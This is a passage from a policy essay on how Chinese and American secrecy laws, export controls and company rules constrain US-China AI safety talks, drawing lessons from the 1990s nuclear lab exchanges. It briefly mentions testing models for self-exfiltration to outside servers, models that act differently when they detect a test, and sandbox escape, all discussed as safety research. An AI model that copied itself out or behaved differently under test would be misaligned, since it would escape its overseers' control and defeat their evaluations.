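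The November rule mainly requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Most joint safety tests on a downloaded model would need far fewer. BIS (2026) announced that the National Security Council and the Treasury, which also leads the official AI dialogue, had written the rule.

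### Classification and government scientists

A 2009 executive order lets US officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government. This normally excludes an AI company's own test results, unless they come from government work. The main exception is nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about their design regardless of who produces it. A company that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon could therefore produce restricted information.

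The Espionage Act of 1917 does not depend on classification either. It punishes people who pass on "information relating to the national defense" when they have reason to believe it could harm the United States or help another country. It is worded much like China's offence of supplying intelligence, but it is narrower because American courts have generally limited it to information the government guards closely.

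Governments can decide to share sensitive safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, a decision no American scientist could have made alone. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the sharing was possible because both countries benefited and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

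Government scientists have less scope for joint work on AI than they once did. The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, and when they renewed it in December 2024, the State Department said it now covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. An American agency could therefore hardly use it to start a joint project on frontier AI. The agreement is a framework for government agencies, so a university professor does not need it to talk to a Chinese colleague.

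In December 2024, Congress barred Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of America's nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*, from Berkeley Lab, a civilian national laboratory, warns staff that working with listed organisations brings legal risk, "reputational or political risk" and extra administration. A scientist who reads this may decide that even a lawful conversation isn't worth the trouble.

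### What companies forbid

Employment contracts restrict what most employees of American AI companies can share more than export law does. These contracts normally require them to keep unreleased models, training methods, chip purchases and security failures confidential. Employees who break them can be fired or sued, and stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government is punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

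A 2016 federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a US official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect someone who warns a foreign scientist, and it may not protect an employee who reports a dangerous model to the government if nobody has broken the law. China's 2026 rules on commercial secrets are broader on this point because they also allow reports to Chinese state bodies to protect the public interest.

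American companies also restrict Chinese customers. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would not serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other countries where it does not offer its products. A Chinese safety institute that wanted to test Anthropic's newest model would need special permission, while an American institute can download the newest Kimi model and start testing it the same day.

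The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers shows how risky it can be to share information even with an American organisation. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

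The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

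Outsiders do not know exactly what the researchers shared, so they cannot judge which account is right. If OpenAI's account is right, employees who follow its written policies have little to fear, but if the researchers' is, even contact that is part of someone's job can lead to dismissal. Either way, a colleague invited to meet Chinese scientists would be wise to get written approval for specific subjects first. That colleague might then refuse to discuss a safety problem because it is not on the approved list, as a Chinese engineer with such a list might, though losing a job is far less serious than prison.

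### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

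The companies did publish that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and so have always existed, and that they do not affect the new US standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Chinese network operators can therefore protect themselves by moving to cryptography built on the same mathematics as those standards, but they cannot tell which of their current systems are most exposed.

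Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The difference suggests that the company withheld the later findings because of the damage they could do, not because the subject itself was secret.

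The joint statement describes consultation with the government, not an order to keep the methods secret. But an employee who explained the methods to a Chinese cryptographer would be disclosing findings that both companies have restricted access to. The employee might also need an export licence, because the Commerce Control List covers some technology for defeating encryption. The methods could no longer count as fundamental research awaiting publication, since the companies have decided not to publish them.

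Some specialists had anticipated this problem. In DigiChina's forum on the May 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Beijing feared American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and deny China access to them while Chinese networks stayed exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested that Washington consider including China in shared arrangements for defending critical infrastructure.

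The objection is that a warning about weak cryptography can also help an attacker. If the Chinese government learned which algorithm was weak, its intelligence agencies could focus their research on it and perhaps read other countries' messages before those countries switched to another. A Chinese laboratory that made the same discovery would have the same reason to tell only its own government. The companies' statement argues that testing still helps because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but defenders who know the details have an advantage over those who don't.

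### Distillation and suspicion of technical questions

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might send a million questions to an American model, collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

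On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that, during talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

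The dispute makes some ordinary safety work look suspicious. To test how often a model gives dangerous answers, researchers may send it tens of thousands of prompts and save every reply, much as a developer would to collect training data. An American company could reduce the risk of its model's replies being used for training by running the test itself and sharing only the scores, but Chinese researchers would then have to trust them.

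American accusations of distillation also make conversation harder. An American who explains how a company detects distillation could help someone avoid detection. A Chinese engineer who explains where a model's training data came from, perhaps to account for a safety failure, could supply evidence for the accusations. Both problems would remain if China repealed its secrecy laws.

### The same facts under both systems

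The table applies both countries' rules to the four invented facts used earlier to explain Chinese law. In each case the speaker works for a private company, has learned something unpublished and wants to tell a foreign expert.

| Fact | American speaker | Chinese speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The company's cluster has 20,000 chips | Company secret; export rules usually do not apply | Company secret; could also count as intelligence |
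| An unreleased model solves 60% of a hacking test | Company secret; the score is unlikely to be controlled technology, but the method behind it might be | Company secret; could also count as intelligence |
| The company is adapting a model for the armed forces | Company secret or classified; arms export rules may cover technical details | May be a state secret or intelligence, even if the work seems routine |
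| A model's safeguards failed and it helped a tester with a pathogen | Company secret; the biological details may need a licence | Company secret; could also count as intelligence, or become a work secret if a state body records it |

The company's consent matters more in the United States than in China. With it, an American could usually disclose the chip count, the test score and the fact that the safeguards had failed, while a Chinese engineer could still be charged with supplying intelligence.

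American and Chinese constraints are most similar for military work. The American arms export rules have their own exclusion for fundamental research, but researchers lose it if they accept certain restrictions on publishing, according to Oklahoma State University. An American who tests autonomous weapons for the Pentagon is therefore likely to say as little about real failures as a Chinese counterpart would.

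### Whether the constraints mirror each other

The American and Chinese systems arguably mirror each other. Both protect military secrets, company secrets and technology that a rival could use. Both include vague terms, and in both countries cautious employers forbid more than the law does. The order to Anthropic showed that the US government can restrict an AI model overnight on a legal theory that specialists had not expected.

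The maximum penalties in the United States and China also overlap. A wilful breach of US export rules can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Giving US national defence information to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in limited cases, death. Supplying state secrets can also bring a life sentence or death in China.

The argument that American export controls and Chinese secrecy laws differ in kind rests on what a speaker can find out before speaking and do afterwards. The American control list is public, as are the exclusions for published information and fundamental research. Chinese law also protects the discussion of public facts, but a speaker may be unable to see the relevant scope list. Even a careful Chinese speaker may therefore be able to conclude only that a remark is probably lawful, whereas a careful American can often confirm that it is.

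Americans can also challenge the rules more openly. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported concern among developers and their customers within a week of the order. The courts offer limited protection, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. But American criminal trials are generally open, even when judges keep particular evidence secret, so lawyers can learn more from past cases than from China's closed trials.

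The second view is more convincing for university scientists, who may discuss unpublished results freely in the United States if they intend to publish them, than for company staff, whose employers keep most of the same facts private in both countries. At a dialogue between engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek, both sides might refuse in similar terms to describe their next model, although the Americans would mainly fear being fired and the Chinese engineers might also fear prison.

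## Arranging talks so that participants run less risk

Organisers of a dialogue choose its subjects and venue, who pays, and what happens to the notes. These choices cannot change what Chinese or American law forbids, but they affect how often a participant has to judge alone, mid-conversation, whether an answer is lawful.

### Which subjects are safe, and for whom

The main analysis of which subjects are safe to discuss is a May 2024 brief by Guest and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They wanted to prevent what they call proliferation and unintended capabilities disclosure.

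Proliferation means spreading knowledge that helps a rival build AI with offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) abilities. Safety research can spread such knowledge by accident. For example, work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. If a rival catches up this way, both countries may be tempted to race and cut corners on safety. More developers would also be building powerful AI, and any of them might be careless.

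Unintended capabilities disclosure means that others learn, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's AI is. Small remarks can reveal this. If an engineer mentions that a company has started testing whether its models can help with a particular weapon, listeners may infer that they plausibly could. A sudden tightening of safeguards suggests the same thing, and so does a delegation that talks mostly about cyberattacks when asked which catastrophes worry it.

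It is less clear whether such disclosures speed up a race. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more disclosure is more dangerous, and a later one in which this holds only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. They therefore base their case mainly on national security.

They sort their lower-risk subjects into seven groups:

- how developers govern their own work
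- national regulation
- international agreements and red lines
- keeping dangerous AI from third countries
- how accidents or misuse could cause a catastrophe
- some technical safety methods
- some model evaluations

The technical methods they prefer make models safer without making them much more useful. Examples include ensuring that several AI systems interact safely, keeping a system from seeking power, and detecting unusual behaviour.

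Guest and Williams consider it safer to discuss tests of a model's evasive abilities, such as copying itself to a server its developer does not control, than tests of offensive ones, such as knowing how to make a bioweapon. Testing for offensive abilities often involves bringing them out, so explaining how to do it could help a rival produce them. A rival would find it harder to use a model's ability to escape its own operators as a weapon.

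The brief considers what a government might lose, but not what might happen to the person speaking. Several subjects rank differently once the speaker's risk under Chinese law is included.

| Subject | Concern in the brief | Legal risk for a Chinese speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines and international institutions | Low | Low |
| Lessons from national regulation | Low | Low for published rules; higher for someone who advised on unpublished drafts |
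| Lessons from a company's own safety practices | Low without non-public technical detail | Needs the company's consent, and may count as intelligence if it reveals what a model can do |
| Unpublished advice on testing for evasion | Fairly low | Higher, because a scientist with state funding may need a secrecy review first |
| A published method that makes models both safer and more capable | Higher | Low |
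| A published hacking test, run on a downloadable model | Higher | Low for the general score; higher for flaws found in Chinese systems |

An organiser who followed the brief alone might invite a Chinese scientist to share unpublished advice on testing for evasion, which could put the scientist at risk. The organiser might also remove a public hacking test from the agenda, even though the scientist could lawfully discuss it. Subjects with a low risk in both columns are the easiest to defend to both governments.

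Another way to choose subjects is to look for concerns that China and the United States already share. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) does this with 44 government, company and expert documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. Researchers read them in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. Two of the researchers independently rated how far the two countries agreed on each, and settled their differences by discussion.

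The study found strong agreement between the two countries' documents on making AI systems reliable, telling users about the systems they interact with, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies and outside experts. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, adversarial testing and external audits. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information about AI systems to third parties. The documents therefore give more support to talks about how to test models than to talks about who should see the results.

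Even with moderate agreement, two delegations could promise to "evaluate chemical risks" and then run tests that measure different things. The Chinese institute CAICT tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it put in the same category as gambling and pornography. American documents addressed how much a model would add to someone's ability to make a chemical weapon.

Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. But all the documents they used are public, which is a legal advantage for a Chinese participant who goes through them line by line with an American counterpart. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the two governments agree on which dangers developers must test for and which results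 would be unacceptable. In unofficial talks, participants could compare their countries' experience with compute thresholds and model registration.

### Rules for the meeting

Organisers can combine several measures, each of which covers only part of the risk.

| Measure | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda cleared in advance | An accusation that a participant raised a sensitive subject alone | Delay; follow-up questions remain uncleared |
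| Public sources only | Most disclosures of secrets | Nobody learns about unreleased models; combining public data can still be a problem for some participants |
| Invented scenarios | Revealing real systems or plans | The lessons may not fit real systems, and an expert's corrections can reveal facts |
| Written rule against asking for non-public facts | Pressure to answer; suspicion that a foreigner directed the speaker | Some useful questions go unasked |
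| Chinese host with official approval | Doubt about whether the meeting is allowed | The host may choose cautious guests and subjects |
| Meeting in China | The need for Chinese participants to get approval to travel | Secrecy laws apply in full, and some foreigners may stay away |
| Meeting in a third country | Suspicion that one of the two governments controls the venue | Chinese participants may need approval to travel |
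| Non-attribution | Embarrassment in public or at work | Outsiders cannot check what anyone said |
| Agreed record | Later disputes about what the group discussed | Bland wording |

There is a legal reason for the rule against asking for non-public facts. China's Counter-Espionage Law covers sensitive material supplied at a foreigner's direction or with a foreigner's funding, so an organiser who pays for a Chinese engineer's flight and sends a list of questions about chip numbers may have provided evidence of both direction and funding. It is safer for each delegation to pay its own way and for written questions to refer only to published work.

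Organisers also need a rule for refusals. Suppose a Chinese engineer answers "no" at three meetings when asked whether the company's models have ever escaped a test, then declines to answer at the fourth. The other participants will guess that one has. All participants should therefore decline that kind of question every time, even when the true answer is reassuring, and the chair should move on without asking for a reason.

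Official approval protects participants best when it is specific. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan said at a Brookings event in October 2026 that a "green light from the top in China" matters even if the talks start small. But general approval for a session does not cover every answer, so the Chinese host could submit the questions beforehand and ask for a written reply that names the office responsible. The reviewers might reject some of the best questions, and Chinese agencies would learn what the foreigners wanted to know.

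Holding meetings in China helps when Chinese experts cannot travel. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes nuclear security workshops that Stanford University ran with Chinese specialists. After 2013, China severely restricted the specialists' foreign travel, so the group met at Stanford's centre at Peking University, though a few senior Chinese colleagues could still visit California. The move kept the workshops going, but it did not change what the specialists could lawfully say.

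### Why non-attribution gives little legal protection

A non-attribution rule, such as the Chatham House rule, protects a scholar who criticises a ministry's policy from being named in a newspaper. It gives much less protection to someone who reveals a secret, because Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes supplying secrets or intelligence to foreigners, whether or not anyone publishes the information or names the speaker.

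The rule is also only a promise among the participants, so it does not stop Chinese investigators from questioning the other Chinese people in the room. Some participants have to report on their foreign contacts when they return. The delegation list may also identify the source of a remark about a large computing cluster, since few Chinese companies have one.

Confidentiality can even hurt a participant who said nothing wrong. If nobody kept notes, an engineer accused of disclosing a test score has little evidence that the group discussed only published results.

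An agreed record of the talks can reduce the risk to participants. After the digital economy dialogue of October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese co-host, the China-U.S. Green Fund, published the conclusions with a list of delegates. The text usually attributes views to "both sides" or to one delegation, so no individual has to defend a particular sentence. The record gives every delegate the same account of the formal talks, though it cannot prove what people said in informal conversations.

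Organisers could also list the public sources that each session used and state that nobody asked for non-public information. A prosecutor would not have to accept such a statement, and a false one would be worse than having no statement.

### The nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

In July 1994, the US State Department asked the Energy Department to set up exchanges between America's three nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) explains how the two governments limited the work. Nancy Prindle managed China programmes at Sandia, one of the American laboratories.

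The exchanges covered arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, especially how to guard and account for nuclear material. The Chinese had wanted to cover more, and during a visit in October 1994 they gave Hecker a list of eight possible areas, including lasers, computational physics and the behaviour of materials under shock waves. The State Department approved only a narrow programme, and Hecker complained that the American bureaucracy was "stifling".

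Officials supervised the exchanges closely but did not take part in them. Six American agencies sat on an oversight group. In China, a steering committee of scientists approved each activity, and COSTIND, the military's science and technology commission, had the final say until a reorganisation in 1998. Each side contributed its own equipment and work, and no American money went to China.

The most important project was a demonstration in mid-1998 of how to protect a room containing nuclear material. It took place at a civilian institute near Beijing, so the Americans could show how to protect a weapons site without entering one. The Chinese provided the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software.

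Keeping officials out also made approval simpler. Yang Fujia, the Chinese physicist who had arranged many of the early contacts, advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". The academy's director could approve visits by foreign scientists, but visits by foreign officials needed permission from higher up. If similar rules apply to an AI laboratory today, including one serving American official in a technical workshop could make the workshop much harder to approve.

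The Chinese institutes did not accept every proposal. In 1996, the Americans suggested a joint study of the vibrations from mining explosions, which would help experts tell these explosions from nuclear tests. Prindle reports that the institute that had conducted China's nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing data that could show how powerful those tests had been.

This fear was reasonable. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what American visitors learned about the rock and depth of China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, took rock samples home from the test site in the early 1980s with his hosts' permission. An AI engineer who describes a data centre's cooling system could similarly reveal its computing power by mistake, since analysts use cooling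 equipment to estimate it.

The hosts were personally open but did not share everything. In October 1994, Hecker found the Chinese scientists candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. Their academy conducted a nuclear test that same week, and Hecker did not know about it at the time.

### Why the exchanges ended

The exchanges ended because of an espionage scandal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported on 25 May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads. The committee also suggested that weapons scientists from the two countries had met without proper control. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) disputed the suggestion about control, saying that "elaborate controls" were in place from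 the start. Livermore had taken part in the exchanges and had its own reputation to defend.

An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more careful conclusion. According to Hecker, it found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and had probably used it to inform its own designs, not to copy American ones. The panel also advised against giving up scientific contacts. But American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged such contacts, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

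The limits were not enough to protect the exchanges politically. The organisers could show which subjects they had approved, but this was weak evidence against the suspicion that participants had discussed others. AI dialogues face the same problem, because an American politician could blame them for an unrelated Chinese advance.

China was later willing to resume work with the weapons laboratories only if a senior American official confirmed in writing that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The head of the US nuclear security agency tried to arrange this in 2005 and 2006, but officials in the Bush administration would accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial". The programme never resumed in its old form. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still proposing to restart the exchanges with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security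 Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

The Chinese scientists had personal reasons to insist, because the scandal had damaged their standing at home. Hu Side, a former director of the academy, told Hecker that many Chinese people had believed the accusations and concluded that their country's nuclear pioneers owed their success to theft. Organisers of AI talks could ask both governments to state in writing that a programme is lawful and useful before it begins, when doing so is politically easier than after a scandal.

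### Sharing a conclusion without the underlying data

Two laboratories can run the same test on their own models without showing each other the models or their scores. American and Chinese scientists planned a simple version of this in the nuclear exchanges. They would use sample problems to compare their methods for finding the source of a release into the atmosphere, which would show whether the methods agreed without applying them to a secret event.

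Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory agree on 100 hacking tasks, the number of attempts allowed and the scoring. Both first test the same downloadable model. If it solves 41 tasks in one laboratory and 29 in the other, their methods differ, perhaps because one gave the model better tools. Once they find the cause, each tests its own unreleased model and keeps the score private. In later meetings they discuss only faults in the test, such as a task that a model can solve by cheating.

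Both laboratories get a better test, and neither learns what the other's unreleased model can do. If their governments later decide to exchange results, the scores will be comparable.

Parallel testing still carries some risk. The laboratory that scored 29 may learn how to get better results from its own models, a form of proliferation that worries Guest and Williams. They also warn that some advice on evaluation makes sense only for models above a certain level, so giving it implies having such a model. For example, a tester who complains that the hardest tasks have become too easy comes close to revealing a model's score. The laboratories could avoid such disclosures by commenting only on what they saw when testing the public model.

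Another method is to report only whether a model passed a threshold that both sides fixed in advance. How much this reveals depends on what the listener expected. In information theory, an answer to which the listener gave probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information. Suppose American experts think there is a 10% chance that a Chinese model can carry out a certain attack:

- "No" had a probability of 0.9 and conveys about 0.15 bits.
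- "Yes" had a probability of 0.1 and conveys about 3.3 bits, roughly 22 times as much.

A warning is the report that foreigners most need, but it reveals a great deal, unlike a reassuring report, which reveals almost nothing. Even a one-word warning could count as intelligence under Chinese law, because it can be a non-public fact that bears on national security.

The main legal advantage of threshold reporting is that officials can approve the wording before the test. They can clear two sentences, one for each result, and decide who may send them. A full report would be much harder to clear in advance because they wouldn't know what it would say.

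The threshold also needs a margin for chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 separate tasks, its score will typically vary by about five tasks between runs, so with a threshold of 50 it could pass one run and fail the next. The two sides would need to agree on repeated runs, or on a range within which the result counts as uncertain.

Reports should also come on fixed dates, since a laboratory that reported "no" every three months and then stopped would in effect have answered "yes". A Chinese institute could combine several companies' results and say only that at least one model had passed. This would hide the company's name, but there are so few developers that foreigners might guess it. Without the name, they would also not know whom to contact about the danger.

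A tester neutral between Beijing and Washington could solve the problem of trust, but not the legal problem. An institute in Singapore would still be foreign under Chinese law, so giving it an unreleased model's score could be as risky as giving it to an American institute. Siddiqui and colleagues cite an Alibaba white paper that tells companies unable to run their own security evaluations to use "a neutral third party organization". They read this as a way to make up for limited capacity, whereas American companies' commitments to outside testing partly reflect a wish for independent checks.

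A Chinese institute could run the test and release only a conclusion that the authorities had approved. The Americans would then have to trust the institute, and if it were a state body, its detailed results might become work secrets. As a compromise, a neutral organisation could write the test and keep the questions sealed until the day of the test, and an institute in each country could run it. This would stop developers from training their models on the questions, but would not prove that either institute had tested a developer's best model.

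Parallel testing is the most practical of these methods for unofficial talks, because nobody has to disclose an unpublished result. Threshold reporting and neutral testers are better suited to governments that can authorise the disclosure.

### Whether safe talks are empty

Critics can object that if participants use only public sources, follow a cleared agenda and avoid questions about unreleased models, they will have nothing worth saying and could just exchange papers by email.

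The nuclear talks provide some support for this view. Brad Roberts reviewed several rounds of US-China Track 1.5 nuclear talks in 2020. According to Hecker's summary, the talks improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrines, terms and fears, but produced no lasting change in policy and did not greatly reduce mistrust. Roberts called for clearer official support and more practical work on reducing risks.

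Talks limited to safe subjects can also involve the wrong people. Hu Side told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. A programme limited to that field would miss almost everyone who designed weapons. Similarly, an AI dialogue about labelling AI-generated images could go on for years without including anyone who tests models for hacking skills.

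The Stanford workshops are better evidence that careful talks can matter. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first said that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. The Americans described their experience of the 11 September 2001 attacks and the nuclear material that the Soviet Union had left at a test site in Kazakhstan. After several visits and workshops, the Chinese specialists accepted that their country had to do more. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, agencies from both countries improved protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities.

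Hecker helped lead this work, so he may overstate its influence. China also had its own reasons to protect the Olympics. Still, the cooperation could be useful without anyone revealing how a Chinese weapon worked.

The workshops also covered North Korea's nuclear programme. Hecker had visited North Korean sites, and the Chinese could compare what he saw with the early years of their own programme. Both groups used expertise from secret work to study a third country. AI experts could do the same with a downloadable model developed in a third country, or with an accident that is already public. A Chinese expert would still have to avoid comparisons with classified work.

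Some of the most useful questions in AI safety concern methods. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by China Daily, suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on how to build test environments ("sandboxes") that contain them. Engineers can discuss published sandbox designs without saying whether one of their own models has escaped.

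Careful talks can also produce some candour. In the agreed text of October 2025, the Chinese delegation acknowledged that China's retaliatory controls on rare earths (metals used in electronics and weapons) could cost the country market share. The criticism is mild, but the delegates accepted it in a public document that carries their names.

The objection therefore holds only for some purposes. Talks that follow these rules will not show an organiser how close an unreleased Chinese model is to a red line. The rules are much less of an obstacle if the aim is to get laboratories in both countries to use better tests. A good way to judge such talks is to check a year later whether any laboratory has changed a test or a safeguard because of them.

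Looser rules would probably produce more information, but Chinese participants would bear more of the risk than their foreign hosts. A Chinese engineer who says too much may go to prison for telling the host something useful.
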